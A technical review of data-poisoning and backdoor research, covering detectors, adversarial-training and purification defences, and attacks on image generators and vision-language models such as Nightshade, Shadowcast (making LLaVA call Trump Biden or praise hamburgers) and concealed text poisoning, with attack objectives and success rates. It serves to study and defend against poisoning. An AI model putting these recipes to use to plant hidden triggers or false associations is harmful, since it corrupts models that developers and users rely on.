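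Attackers who control the training process, not just part of the data, have also reduced latent separability. The defender may then never see the training samples and has to examine the finished network. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between detecting corrupted samples and detecting corrupted models.

In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) improved several detectors of the second kind. For each class, one of these detectors, MMBD, searches for an input that the network assigns to that class by the largest possible margin over all others. It reports a backdoor if one class has an unusually large margin. A network often responds very strongly to a trigger, so the attacker's target class tends to have such a margin.

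Some classes have large margins without a backdoor because their ordinary features are so distinctive. In a simplified network with two features, one represents the ordinary appearance of the class being tested and the other represents a trigger. The clean class "truck" has weights of (6, 0), and the backdoored class "frog" has weights of (4, 3). For inputs of length 1, the highest possible score is the length of the weight vector, which is 6 for "truck" and 5 for "frog", so a detector that picks the highest score would suspect "truck" instead of "frog".

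*Class subspace orthogonalization* removes the contribution of the ordinary features. If the search may use only inputs at right angles to them, the highest score is 0 for "truck" and 3 for "frog", and the backdoored class stands out. In a deep network, the ordinary features aren't so easy to isolate. Yang and colleagues estimate them from ten clean pictures per class and add a penalty to the search for class $k$:

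$$\max_z\;\Big[g_k(z)-\max_{j\ne k}g_j(z)\Big]-\lambda\,C_k(z)$$

Here $g_k(z)$ is the network's score for class $k$ on input $z$, and $C_k(z)$ measures how similar the features of $z$ are to the ordinary features of class $k$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The table compares the two versions on CIFAR-10. Each percentage comes from ten networks, with five runs of the detector on each. A detection counts only if the detector identifies the correct class.

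| Networks tested | MMBD | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean networks wrongly reported as backdoored | 14% | 4% |
| Narcissus | 16% | 56% |
| Label-consistent backdoor of Turner and colleagues, 5% poisoned | 30% | 76% |
| Attacker controlled training to reduce latent separability | 0% | 40% |

The last row shows that an attack can hide the difference between poisoned and clean samples without removing every trace of the backdoor from the network. The improvement from 0% to 40% is large, but the better detector still missed most of these backdoors, and ten networks are too few to measure the rate accurately. If the five runs on each network tend to agree, the standard error is about 15 percentage points.

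Correctly labelled samples can make this kind of detection harder even when the attack also uses wrong labels. Yang and colleagues trained networks with a patch that was meant to affect pictures from only one class. When they also put the patch on some pictures from other classes and kept their labels correct, the networks learned to ignore the patch on pictures from those classes. As they added more of these pictures, detection by the improved method fell from 96% to 46%, while the attack's success rate fell only from 92% to 89%.

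False alarms matter for networks as well as samples. Another detector in the comparison, BTI-DBF, found the target class of a simple patch backdoor in 72% of runs, but it also flagged every clean CIFAR-10 network as backdoored. The improved version of MMBD has a false alarm rate of 4%, but if one in a hundred downloaded networks had a backdoor of the kind in the last row of the table, only about 9% of MMBD's alarms would be correct.

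An alarm that identifies the right class is still useful to a developer who has the training data, because searching one class is much quicker than searching the whole dataset. But this method looks for a pattern that makes the network favour one class. An attack like Poison Frogs uses no trigger and changes how the network classifies a single photograph, so it may leave no such pattern.

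## Do adversarial training by the defender and data cleaning remove the effect?

A developer who can't find the poisons can still try to make them harmless by changing how the network trains or by slightly altering every training picture. Adversarial training is the obvious candidate because it is meant to shrink the large effects that tiny pixel changes can have inside a network, and both poisons and adversarial examples rely on those effects.

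### Why a robust network should prevent collisions

Suppose that a frog photograph and the target aeroplane are 10 units apart in feature space, and that an attacker who may change each pixel value by 8 can move the frog's features by up to 9 units. The poison then ends up 1 unit from the target. If adversarial training reduces the largest possible movement to 2 units, the poison can come no closer than 8 units. In general, if $D$ is the distance between the base and the target and $K$ is the largest movement that the budget allows, then

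$$\|f(p)-f(t)\|\;\ge\;D-K$$

Adversarial training keeps $K$ small only indirectly, because it stabilises the network's output but not every feature. It must also keep different classes far apart, because shrinking $D$ as much as $K$ offers no protection.

The argument covers only the kind of change the network trained on. The overlay in the Poison Frogs attack is far larger than a budget of 8 allows. A visible trigger changes only a few pixels, but by a large amount. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels covers 27 colour values, and changing each by 128 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 665. An $\ell_2$ budget of 300, which Turner and colleagues chose for their poisons, would not include it. The inequality also does not cover gradient matching, which works without a collision.

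### A guarantee about average accuracy

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that adversarial training limits the damage from attacks that lower overall accuracy with correctly labelled poisons. If the attacker moved a picture by at most $\varepsilon$, the original is also at most $\varepsilon$ away from the altered version. Adversarial training prepares the network for the worst picture within that distance, which is at least as hard as the original. Averaged over all the data, this gives

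$$R_{\text{clean}}(f,\mathcal D)\;\le\;R_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat{\mathcal D})$$

The left side is the average loss on clean pictures, and the right side is the average worst-case loss around the poisoned ones. The defender's budget must be at least as large as the attacker's, measured in the same norm.

Results from Fowl and colleagues show why this helps. Networks trained on their poisoned pictures fitted those pictures almost perfectly but classified the unaltered originals as badly as new test pictures, so the originals had become adversarial examples for the networks.

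The guarantee applies to an average, so a network can meet it and still misclassify one particular aeroplane. It doesn't cover backdoors either, because test pictures with a trigger aren't part of the clean data.

Tao and colleagues used six attacks to alter every CIFAR-10 training image, changing pixel values by at most 8 out of 255, then trained ResNet-18s on the altered images.

| Training method | Accuracy after training on clean data | Accuracy after training on poisoned data, range over six attacks |
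|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.62% | 9.40–61.35% |
| With random noise | 94.26% | 10.52–63.36% |
| Adversarial | 85.18% | 82.84–86.74% |

Adversarial training was almost as accurate on poisoned data as on clean data. On clean data, however, it is nine points less accurate than ordinary training. One of the six attacks adds the same random pattern to every picture in a class and took about six seconds to prepare. It reduced the accuracy of ordinary training to 10.12%, while adversarial training still reached 84.57%.

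The defender doesn't need to guess the attacker's budget exactly. When the attacker had an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), the best budget for the defender was between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the attack. This is less than the budget in the theorem, but the theorem gives only a sufficient condition.

The kind of change allowed during adversarial training matters more. In one test, each training picture consisted of a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, and both indicated the class. Networks trained normally used only the digit. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with the same budget for the whole picture, but the resulting VGG-16 had an accuracy of 51.6% when the digits were uninformative, close to chance for two classes. Tao and colleagues let the digit change freely during training and kept the photograph fixed, which raised this accuracy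 to 91.2%. Adversarial training can therefore stop a network from relying on even a plainly visible shortcut, but here the researchers knew where the shortcut was.

### Training on poisons made during training

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, replaced the adversarial examples in adversarial training with poisons. For each batch of training pictures, their method carries out four steps:

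1. It assigns about 75% of the pictures to a "poison" group and treats the rest as temporary targets.
2. It picks a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label in the poison group.
3. It alters the poison group with a few rounds of a known attack, such as gradient matching, so that training on these pictures would push the targets towards the wrong label.
4. It trains the network on both groups with their original labels.

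The network therefore trains on each set of poisons together with the correctly labelled pictures that they attack. The defender doesn't need to know the real target or have any verified data. Five rounds of gradient matching are enough, compared with 250 in the original attack, because the defender can use the network being trained, while an attacker has to rely on a surrogate.

In networks trained from scratch, the defence reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0% and of MetaPoison from 69.5% to 10%. When the victim trained only the last layer, the success rate of Poison Frogs fell from 100% to 15% if the defence used that same attack in training, and to 0% if it used gradient matching. Training against a strong attack therefore also helped against others. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

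The attackers in these tests knew the defence. They trained their surrogates with the same method and settings as the defender, and when the victim started from a pretrained network, they had that network too. This is a much harder test than running old poisons against a new defence, although the attackers still used existing attack methods.

Plots of the feature space suggest how the defence works. The poisons of a bullseye polytope attack no longer gathered around the target. Those that did come close were, in feature space, mislabelled pictures, and the network classified them as members of the target's class despite their labels.

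Defending against gradient matching this way lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 92.01% to 88.32% and lengthened training from 16 minutes to over four hours. The next table compares several defences against the bullseye polytope attack when the victim trained only the last layer. The attacker had 500 poisons and could change each pixel value by up to 16.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time in minutes |
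|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% | 8 |
| Random noise on the pictures | 90% | 90.45% | 9 |
| Noise on the gradients, strongest setting | 85% | 69.78% | 8 |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.09% | 9 |
| Adversarial training, budget 8 | 5% | 77.80% | 42 |
| Training on poisons, 50% of each batch | 70% | 89.83% | 35 |
| Training on poisons, 75% of each batch | 10% | 88.64% | 40 |

Filtering by spectral signatures worked best against bullseye attacks and barely reduced accuracy. But Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisons, and 500 poisons around one picture are easy to find. Against gradient matching on a network trained from scratch, the filters protected much less than training on poisons did. Ordinary adversarial training also stopped most bullseye attacks, even when its perturbations were limited to half the size of the attacker's, but it lowered accuracy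 by 14 points.

A developer can also publish a pretrained network that already has this protection. When Geiping and colleagues trained the base network on poisons but fitted the last layer normally, the bullseye polytope attack succeeded in 20% of trials.

### Adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

Backdoor triggers often fall outside the range of perturbations that the defender's adversarial training covers, and the training can then make the attack more effective. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a small sticker on 5% of the training pictures, all correctly labelled and all from the class that the trigger was meant to produce. They did nothing else to strengthen the attack.

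| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 98.8% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 79.3% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% | 55.5% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, adversarial training raised the attack's success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%. Weng and colleagues explain that a robust network relies on large, visible features, such as a sticker that always accompanies one class. But they also found an increase for a trigger that removes the blue from a small region, which they consider hard for people to see.

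Turner and colleagues strengthened their clean-label backdoor by making the poisons' ordinary features harder to learn from, which suggests an explanation for both triggers. Adversarial training alters every picture in much the same way. On CIFAR-10, it could change each pixel value by at most 8, too little to hide a sticker or restore a missing colour. Adversarial training may therefore help the attacker by making ordinary features harder to learn from while leaving the trigger visible.

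The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020) favours a narrower claim than a general trade-off. It says that robust networks use different features from ordinary ones, and so tend to pick up triggers that are consistent with the class. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) supports this caution, because its backdoor uses wrong labels and adversarial training nearly eliminated it, cutting its success rate from 100% to at most 5%. Poisoning 5% of the data raised the adversarially trained network's error on its own training set from 2% to 7%, as if the network had not fitted the poisons, whose labels conflict with their content. Correctly labelled poisons do not create this conflict.

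The effect of adversarial training depends on the changes made to the training pictures as well as on the labels. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared several kinds and sizes of change in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. When the poison was a patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack's success rate rose with the $\ell_\infty$ budget and reached 100% at 12 out of 255, but fell to nearly zero at 16, where accuracy on clean pictures was only about 70%. Training on pictures whose pixels had been moved slightly, instead of brightened or darkened, also brought the success rate close to zero and kept accuracy at about 85%. They suggest that moving the pixels distorts the patch.

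The same spatial training did little against an attack that blends a faint cartoon over the whole picture, which still succeeded about 80% of the time. Ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 4 cut that attack's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%. Every type of adversarial training tested easily removed WaNet's warp, even though people often miss it.

Since a defender doesn't know the trigger, Gao and colleagues used adversarial training that combined spatial changes with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, but accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by almost 20 points and one attack still succeeded 22.88% of the time. The journal version of *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* concludes that adversarial training with the common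 types of change works only against certain triggers.

More robustness doesn't always mean more protection from accidental backdoors either. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* searched for them in adversarially trained ImageNet networks. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, the success rate of one backdoor fell to 20%, but at a budget of 3, another search method found one with a 60% success rate.

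*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested adversarial training against Grond, the backdoor with correctly labelled poisoned samples that leaves the least trace in the network's parameters. On three CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial training did not reduce Grond's success rate, though it greatly improved resistance to ordinary adversarial examples. Adversarial training might have been expected to work well here, because Grond's trigger is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation.

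### Poisons designed for adversarially trained networks

The attacks that Tao and colleagues tested used ordinary networks, or no network, to compute their changes. Such changes mostly affect weak features that an adversarially trained network ignores. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) instead make different classes share features, which makes the pictures less useful for any kind of training.

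*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), which covers data altered to prevent models from learning from it, describes two versions of this attack. Let $\mu_y$ be the average feature vector of the picture's own class and $\mu_{y'}$ that of the nearest other class. The attacker solves one of

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-\mu_y\|\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-\mu_{y'}\|$$

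The "push" version on the left moves each picture away from its own class. The "pull" version on the right resembles feature collision, but it moves whole classes into one another rather than a few poisons towards one target.

A simplified example with one feature shows how this can defeat a defender whose budget equals the attacker's. Suppose frogs have the value 0, aeroplanes have the value 30, and both budgets are 8. With adversarial training on clean data, the classifier must recognise frogs from −8 to 8 and aeroplanes from 22 to 38, which is easy. If the attacker moves the frogs to 8 and the aeroplanes to 22, the ranges become 0 to 16 and 14 to 30. These overlap between 14 and 16, so no classifier can get both ranges entirely right.

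This is consistent with the theorem. The loss on clean pictures is still no higher than the worst-case loss on poisoned ones, but the attacker has made it impossible to reduce that worst-case loss to zero.

On CIFAR-10, with the attacker's and defender's perturbation budgets both set to 8/255, the attack lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by 13.31 percentage points. Wen and colleagues say this is seven times the effect of earlier methods and equivalent to discarding 83% of the training data. Adversarial training still helps, because a network that would otherwise have reached about 85% accuracy, as in the tests by Tao and colleagues, would keep about 72%, far more than ordinary training achieved under most of the attacks in those tests.

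Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, adapted gradient matching to misclassify one chosen picture. Ordinary gradient matching fails here because the network never trains on the poison $p$ itself. It trains on $\tilde p$, the hardest picture within the defender's budget $\varepsilon_0$ of the poison. The attacker therefore computes the gradients on an adversarially trained surrogate and tries to match the gradient of $\tilde p$ to that of the mislabelled target:

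$$\min_{\|p-b\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;d\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\tilde p,y),\;\nabla_\theta L(\theta,t,y^*)\big),\qquad \tilde p=\arg\max_{\|x-p\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_0}L(\theta,x,y)$$

Here $d$ measures how much the gradients differ. Solving this exactly is slow, so Zhang and colleagues split the task into matching the poison's own gradient to the target's and looking for poisons whose gradient hardly changes when the defender alters them. The attacker has the training data and knows that the victim will use adversarial training, but doesn't know which network the victim will use.

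The paper reports that adversarial training can still be poisoned, but that the unaltered target can be misclassified only if the attacker's budget is larger than the defender's. This would force the attacker to make larger changes, which people are more likely to notice. The paper also describes a second attack that puts a small visible sticker on every training picture to lower overall accuracy, and acknowledges that a defender could adapt to either method.

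Gao and colleagues tried a similar approach for backdoors, but their attack succeeded less than 3% of the time against adversarial training with a budget of 8, even when the attacker could change pixel values by 16. The same attack succeeded only 48.68% of the time on an ordinary network, so the low rate against adversarial training is weak evidence that a better attack would also fail.

### Augmentation, noise and purification

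Some defences need less computation than adversarial training because they alter all the training pictures without searching for the worst change. Developers already use random crops and flips to improve accuracy, but these give little protection against gradient matching if the attacker accounts for them when making the poisons.

Stronger augmentation can simulate the attack during training. Geiping and colleagues point out that *mixup*, which blends pairs of training pictures, in effect simulates an attack that uses faint overlays. *Cutout*, which covers part of a picture with a grey square, simulates a simple patch attack. Mixup may therefore help against overlays like those in Poison Frogs, which exceed the usual limits on pixel changes.

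They tested this idea on backdoors that used a 4-by-4-pixel patch in 5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. Pasting in random pieces of other training pictures, as in the *CutMix* augmentation, reduced the attack's success rate from 69.89% to 25.80% for a noisy patch and from 79.68% to 25.62% for a small logo. Accuracy stayed above 91%, and training took no longer than usual. Random noise patches worked almost as well against the noisy trigger but left the logo's success rate at 66.06%. Searching for the worst possible patch took six hours and hardly helped, apparently because the search is difficult.

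Added noise is a poorer bargain than adversarial training. Gao and colleagues compared the two at similar accuracy on clean pictures:

| Backdoor and defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, random shifts of the pixels | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Patch, adversarial shifts of the pixels | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Blended cartoon, random noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Blended cartoon, adversarial changes | 87.17% | 4.56% |

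More noise weakened the cartoon attack further, to 12.53%, but accuracy fell to 79.38%. Noise takes almost no computing time, since the defender doesn't have to calculate gradients, but it is inefficient because most random changes have little effect on the features the attacker uses.

In *purification*, a generative model reconstructs every training picture before the classifier trains on it. For example, the developer can add noise to a picture and have a diffusion model remove it. The diffusion model fills in details that are common in its own training data, so it should replace a faint adversarial pattern with ordinary texture. Each picture needs many denoising steps, but the developer only has to purify it once, and the classifier can then train as usual. The developer must add enough noise to disrupt the poison without destroying details that distinguish the classes. The generative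 model must also come from a source that the attacker hasn't poisoned.

Purification should work best on fine-grained changes and worst on changes that look like ordinary picture content. Attackers already have a reason to use the second kind, since common augmentation easily disturbs low-level patterns. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* describes a method that, for this reason, hides the high-level features of whole images in the training pictures. Poisons made with the help of a diffusion model may be even harder to purify, because a similar model could reproduce their altered content as if it were normal.

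## Does the approach carry over to generative and multimodal models?

Most of the attacks described so far target classifiers, whose training pictures each have a label from a fixed list. Image generators and models that answer questions about pictures train on pictures with captions in place of labels. A poisoned sample is correctly labelled if a person would accept the caption as a description of the picture. The attacker tries to make the picture's features overlap with those of pictures of another concept.

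Feature overlap affects models that describe pictures differently from models that generate them. Suppose a picture looks like a dog and is captioned "a dog", but has the features of a cat. A model that describes pictures learns to call those features "dog", so it makes mistakes on real cats. A model that generates pictures learns to produce cat features for the word "dog", so a user who asks for a dog gets a cat.

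### Nightshade: poisoning an image generator

Shawn Shan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, and his colleagues built a tool that exploits the second case. They offer it to artists and companies as a deterrent against developers who train on their pictures without permission. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, start from a real dog photograph $x$ with a suitable caption and a cat picture $a$, and look for a change $\delta$ that minimises

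$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(a)\|_2^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\text{LPIPS}(\delta)-0.07,\;0\big)$$

Here $F$ is the image feature extractor of a text-to-image model. The feature term is the same as in the Poison Frogs attack. The other term penalizes perceptual distance instead of pixel changes, and only when that distance exceeds 0.07.

The attacker generates the cat pictures with the prompt "a photo of a cat", so they show cats in the most typical form the generator produces. The attacker also chooses captions that focus on the word "dog". Ordinary training pictures vary so much that their effects on the network partly cancel out, while these poisons all push it in the same direction.

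This consistency seems to matter more for the strength of the attack than the overlap does. Shan and colleagues also made poisons with Glaze, an earlier tool that shifts a picture's features to stop people from copying an artist's style. A successful attack then took 800 poisons, about as many as when they paired cat pictures with dog captions. Overlap hides the mismatch between caption and content, but it doesn't by itself make a poison more effective.

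The Nightshade paper tests its attack on one image generator trained from scratch on a million captioned pictures and on three pretrained generators trained further on 100,000 new ones. With 50 poisoned samples, 70–80% of the generated pictures failed to show the requested concept, and with 200, more than 84% failed. Without poisoning, fewer than 8% failed. When the attacker computed the 200 samples on a different model from the victim's, 72–90% failed.

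The word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions in LAION-Aesthetic, a public training collection. At that rate, 100,000 new training pictures would include about a hundred pictures of dogs. Adding a hundred poisoned dog pictures would double that number, even though they would make up only about 0.1% of the data.

The number of poisoned pictures needed also grows with the amount of clean data. For the generator trained from scratch, the number needed was about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. The pretrained generators had learned each concept from 986,000 related pictures on average. If the same ratio held at that scale, poisoning such a generator during its initial training would take about 20,000 pictures per concept. The figure of a hundred therefore applies to small training sets and to updates of existing models.

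The damage spreads to related words, so a user can't avoid it by asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog". After 100 poisoned pictures for one concept, a pretrained generator failed on 85% of requests for that concept, 76% of requests for the concepts closest in meaning and 5% of requests for distant ones. Poisoning 250 concepts at once also damaged output for unrelated requests, but at 100 poisoned pictures per concept this takes 25,000 pictures, a fifth of the data in the update.

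### Do people or filters notice Nightshade's changes?

Shan and colleagues say that the poisons look identical to the originals, but they show only examples. Their 185 participants rated the pictures that the poisoned generators produced, not the poisons. A perceptual distance of 0.07 doesn't establish that people can't see the changes. In tests by Liu and colleagues, people flagged nearly all the pictures with a visible square, although their perceptual distance from the originals was about the same. Nightshade's changes may be harder to see than a square with the same score, because they aren't confined to one spot.

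The evidence on filters is better. Web-scale datasets are usually filtered with an *alignment model*, which scores how well each caption fits its picture. Shan and colleagues set such a filter to flag 10% of clean pairs. It caught 89% of the poisons with openly mismatched captions but only 47% of Nightshade's. Removing the flagged pairs lowered the attack's success rate by less than 4%, because 159 of the 300 poisons remained, more than the attack needed. A filter based on unusually high training loss also caught 47%, and one based on unusual gradients caught less than 32%.

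They also report that 63% of the pairs flagged by the alignment filter were poisons. That figure can't apply to a real dataset. With 300 poisons among 100,000 clean pairs, the filter would flag 141 poisons and 10,000 clean pairs, so only about 1.4% of flagged pairs would be poisons.

The alignment filter misses many poisons because its features differ from the generator's. The altered dog resembles a cat in the generator's features but still resembles a dog in the alignment model's. Replacing all the captions with automatically written ones fails for the same reason, since the captioning model also labels the image a dog. A filter that used the generator's features should do better, much as a vote among neighbours in feature space finds poison frogs. Shan and colleagues suggest a customised alignment model but leave it to future work.

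Later researchers tried to find the changes themselves. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a detector by Foerster and colleagues. LightShed trains a network to ignore what a picture shows and reproduce only the change $\hat\delta$ that a protection tool has added. If $\hat\delta$ contains enough information, measured by its entropy, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the change:

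$$x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat\delta$$

The method relies on such changes being more regular than the pictures they alter. It reportedly accurately reconstructs changes made by Glaze and tools like Nightshade, even after the picture has been moderately edited.

A detector trained on known tools can fail on others. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) tested LightShed on Mist, another tool against style copying. Participants preferred clean pictures to those processed by LightShed in over 85% of cases, both for quality and for fit to the concept. The paper also removed protections with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model not specially trained for the task. Participants found its pictures a better fit for the concept than those from LightShed and another removal method in 87–100% of pairs. These judgements of pictures don't establish that a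 generator trained on pictures cleaned of Nightshade would behave normally.

### Shadowcast: poisoning a model that describes pictures

A *vision-language model* takes a picture and a question as input and answers in words. It usually combines a vision encoder, which turns the picture into features, with a language model that reads those features. Developers often freeze the encoder when they fine-tune the rest of the model, and feature collision works best on classifiers when the feature extractor is frozen in the same way.

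Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, made a model mistake pictures of Donald Trump for Joe Biden. Each poison $p$ starts from a photograph $d$ of Biden and imitates the features of a photograph $o$ of Trump:

$$\min_p\;\|F(p)-F(o)\|_2\qquad\text{with}\qquad\|p-d\|_\infty\le 8/255$$

The poisoned image looks like Biden, and a language model writes an accurate caption that clearly names him. During fine-tuning, the victim model learns to output "Biden" for features that the encoder also computes for images of Trump.

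Xu and colleagues tested Shadowcast on LLaVA-1.5, which they fine-tuned on 3,500 clean pictures with detailed descriptions. With 50 poisons added, the model identified Trump as Biden in more than 95% of test pictures. In a similar attack, it identified a car's engine warning light as a low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. The attacker had not used any of the 200 test pictures, so the effect extends beyond the photographs that the poisons imitate to others of the same person or light. Poison Frogs targeted only one photograph, whereas Shadowcast pairs many different pictures of the two concepts, so its poisons cover more of the other concept's region in feature space.

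The small training set probably helped the attack, because a general collection of 3,500 pictures is unlikely to contain many photographs of Trump that would teach the model the right answer.

Other attacks changed an opinion in the model's answer instead of a name. Xu and colleagues altered pictures of healthy meals to imitate the features of hamburgers and fries, and paired them with captions explaining why the meals were healthy. The poisoned model then praised the nutritional value of a hamburger, sometimes by describing vegetables that weren't in the picture. In another task, it described video games as good for children's physical health. The clean model already did this for about half of the test pictures, so the success rates for that task start from a high baseline.

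Poisons computed on two other vision-language models with different encoders were less effective but mostly still worked. The attack also survived random cropping during training, and in three of the four tasks it survived JPEG compression of the training images. Xu and colleagues improved its resistance to compression by simulating compression while making the poisons.

Shadowcast is the clearest case of feature-space overlap outside classification. The search minimises the feature distance directly, and because the encoder is frozen, training doesn't change the poisons' features. The evidence that people wouldn't notice the poisons is much weaker. Eleven participants rated the model's answers for coherence and relevance, but nobody tested whether people could spot the altered pictures. In other studies, people often recognised noise with the same limit of 8 out of 255 when they knew what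 to look for. Xu and colleagues also didn't test any defence designed to find or neutralise poisons, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

*HalluProbe* has since proposed a way to check a trained vision-language model for backdoors. The method adds heavy noise to ordinary photographs and changes how the model chooses words, so that the output depends more on learned language patterns than on the picture. A clean model then makes varied mistakes, while a backdoored one tends to repeat the attacker's word, for example by describing a skier as a dog. The detector measures how much more often the most frequent mistaken word appears than the second most frequent.

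The method classified 87.5–97.9% of models correctly across three models and six attacks. But the paper deliberately concentrates on attacks with altered labels and didn't test Shadowcast. The method might detect Shadowcast's repeated mentions of Biden, but it might also flag a model whose developer had added fifty unpoisoned photographs of him.

### InvLBA: a trigger in the generator's latent code

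InvLBA, the attack in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, poisons generated pictures that a developer adds to a classifier's small training set. It puts the trigger into a picture's latent code $z$, the list of numbers from which a diffusion model produces the pixels:

$$z'=(1+w)\,z+b$$

The values $w$ and $b$ are the trigger and are the same for every poison. To find them, the attacker passes pictures of all classes through this change and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until a frozen surrogate classifier assigns the results to the chosen class. Differentiating through every denoising step would be impractical, so the search uses a single-step estimate of the finished picture. To make the poisons, the attacker takes only pictures already in the chosen class, limits the change to the latent code and runs the remaining denoising steps normally.

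With a fifth of that class poisoned, the attack succeeded 98.27% of the time on a small version of CIFAR-10, 72.44% on ten ImageNet classes and 39.91% on pictures of 196 types of car. It averaged 71.74% over six datasets. The best earlier attack, Narcissus, averaged 25.31% without generated pictures and 18.35% with them. Narcissus did far better in other tests on the full CIFAR-10, so the small datasets and the settings chosen to keep its trigger invisible may have lowered its scores here.

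The attacker trains the trigger to make a clean surrogate choose the desired class, so the trigger may also work to some extent on a classifier trained without poisoned samples. The success rates alone don't show how much the poisoning contributes.

The paper explains the results differently, arguing that a trigger works better if it makes pictures of the chosen class harder for a clean network to recognise, as in the attack of Turner and colleagues. On the ImageNet pictures, a clean network's average confidence in the correct class was 0.38 with InvLBA's trigger and 0.45 with earlier triggers. The difference is modest, and it fits poorly with the search, which favours triggers that make the surrogate *more* confident in that class.

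Participants who looked for InvLBA's poisons did no better than chance, which is stronger evidence that the pictures are inconspicuous than Nightshade or Shadowcast provides. But InvLBA doesn't show feature-space overlap, because its objective uses only the classifier's output and has no term that brings a poison close to pictures of another class.

It also reports that DataElixir, a diffusion-based purification method, reduced the success rate from 98.27% to 78.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.44% to 51.20% on ImageNet. This fits the concern that poisons made with a diffusion model are harder to purify.

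### Associative poisoning: ordinary pictures in unusual proportions

An attacker can also poison a generative model without making any single sample suspicious. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack that changes how often two features occur together while keeping the frequency of each the same.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 faces, half of them smiling and half wearing glasses, with no connection between the two. The attacker swaps 15 smiling faces without glasses for 15 smiling faces with glasses, and 15 unsmiling faces with glasses for 15 unsmiling faces without them.

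| | Glasses | No glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, before | 25 | 25 |
| Not smiling, before | 25 | 25 |
| Smiling, after | 40 | 10 |
| Not smiling, after | 10 | 40 |

There are still 50 smiles and 50 pairs of glasses, but a generator trained on the new set will learn that they go together. If $u$ and $v$ are the shares of faces without each feature, and the attacker moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the data into each of the two growing groups, the correlation rises from 0 to

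$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{u(1-u)\,v(1-v)}}$$

In the example, this is 0.15 divided by 0.25, or 0.6. Reversing the procedure can remove a real association, such as one between a symptom and a disease in synthetic medical data.

Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on two image generators, using datasets of faces and food. They report that it changed the associations between features in the generated pictures but left each feature's frequency and the overall picture quality about the same. They conclude that people wouldn't notice the attack, though they measured picture quality with a statistical comparison between generated and real pictures, not with human judgements.

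The attack needs no overlap in feature space, since a picture of a smiling face with glasses can be an ordinary photograph with ordinary features. It also differs from *VagueGAN*, which poisons an image generator by altering individual pictures.

A defender has to examine the dataset as a whole. Mohus and colleagues say that the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of features, but for pairs it grows only with the square of that number. Forty features form 780 pairs, which a computer can count easily. It is harder to know what the counts should be, because a defender without a clean version of the data can't tell a planted association from a real one. The attacker may also choose a feature that nobody has labelled.

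### Why text resists the image recipe

An attacker can change thousands of colour values in a picture slightly, for example from 100 to 101, without anyone noticing. But the smallest possible edit to a sentence replaces one word or character with another, which a reader can see. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and an attacker can calculate in which direction to shift them, but usually no word matches the shifted numbers.

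Nightshade and Shadowcast avoid this problem because they hide the change in the image and leave the caption natural. In text-only data, a poisoned sample looks natural if it is fluent and its content is plausible. These are separate requirements, since a fluent sentence can make an absurd claim.

An early attack concealed the phrase that activates the backdoor. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2021) added 50 examples to the training data of a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The trained model then frequently answered "positive" when a text mentioned James Bond. None of the 50 examples contained that name, so a developer who searched the training data for it would not have found them. Because the researchers chose the words with a gradient-based search for this effect, the result shows that a text poison can hide its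 purpose, but not that the poisoned sentences read naturally.

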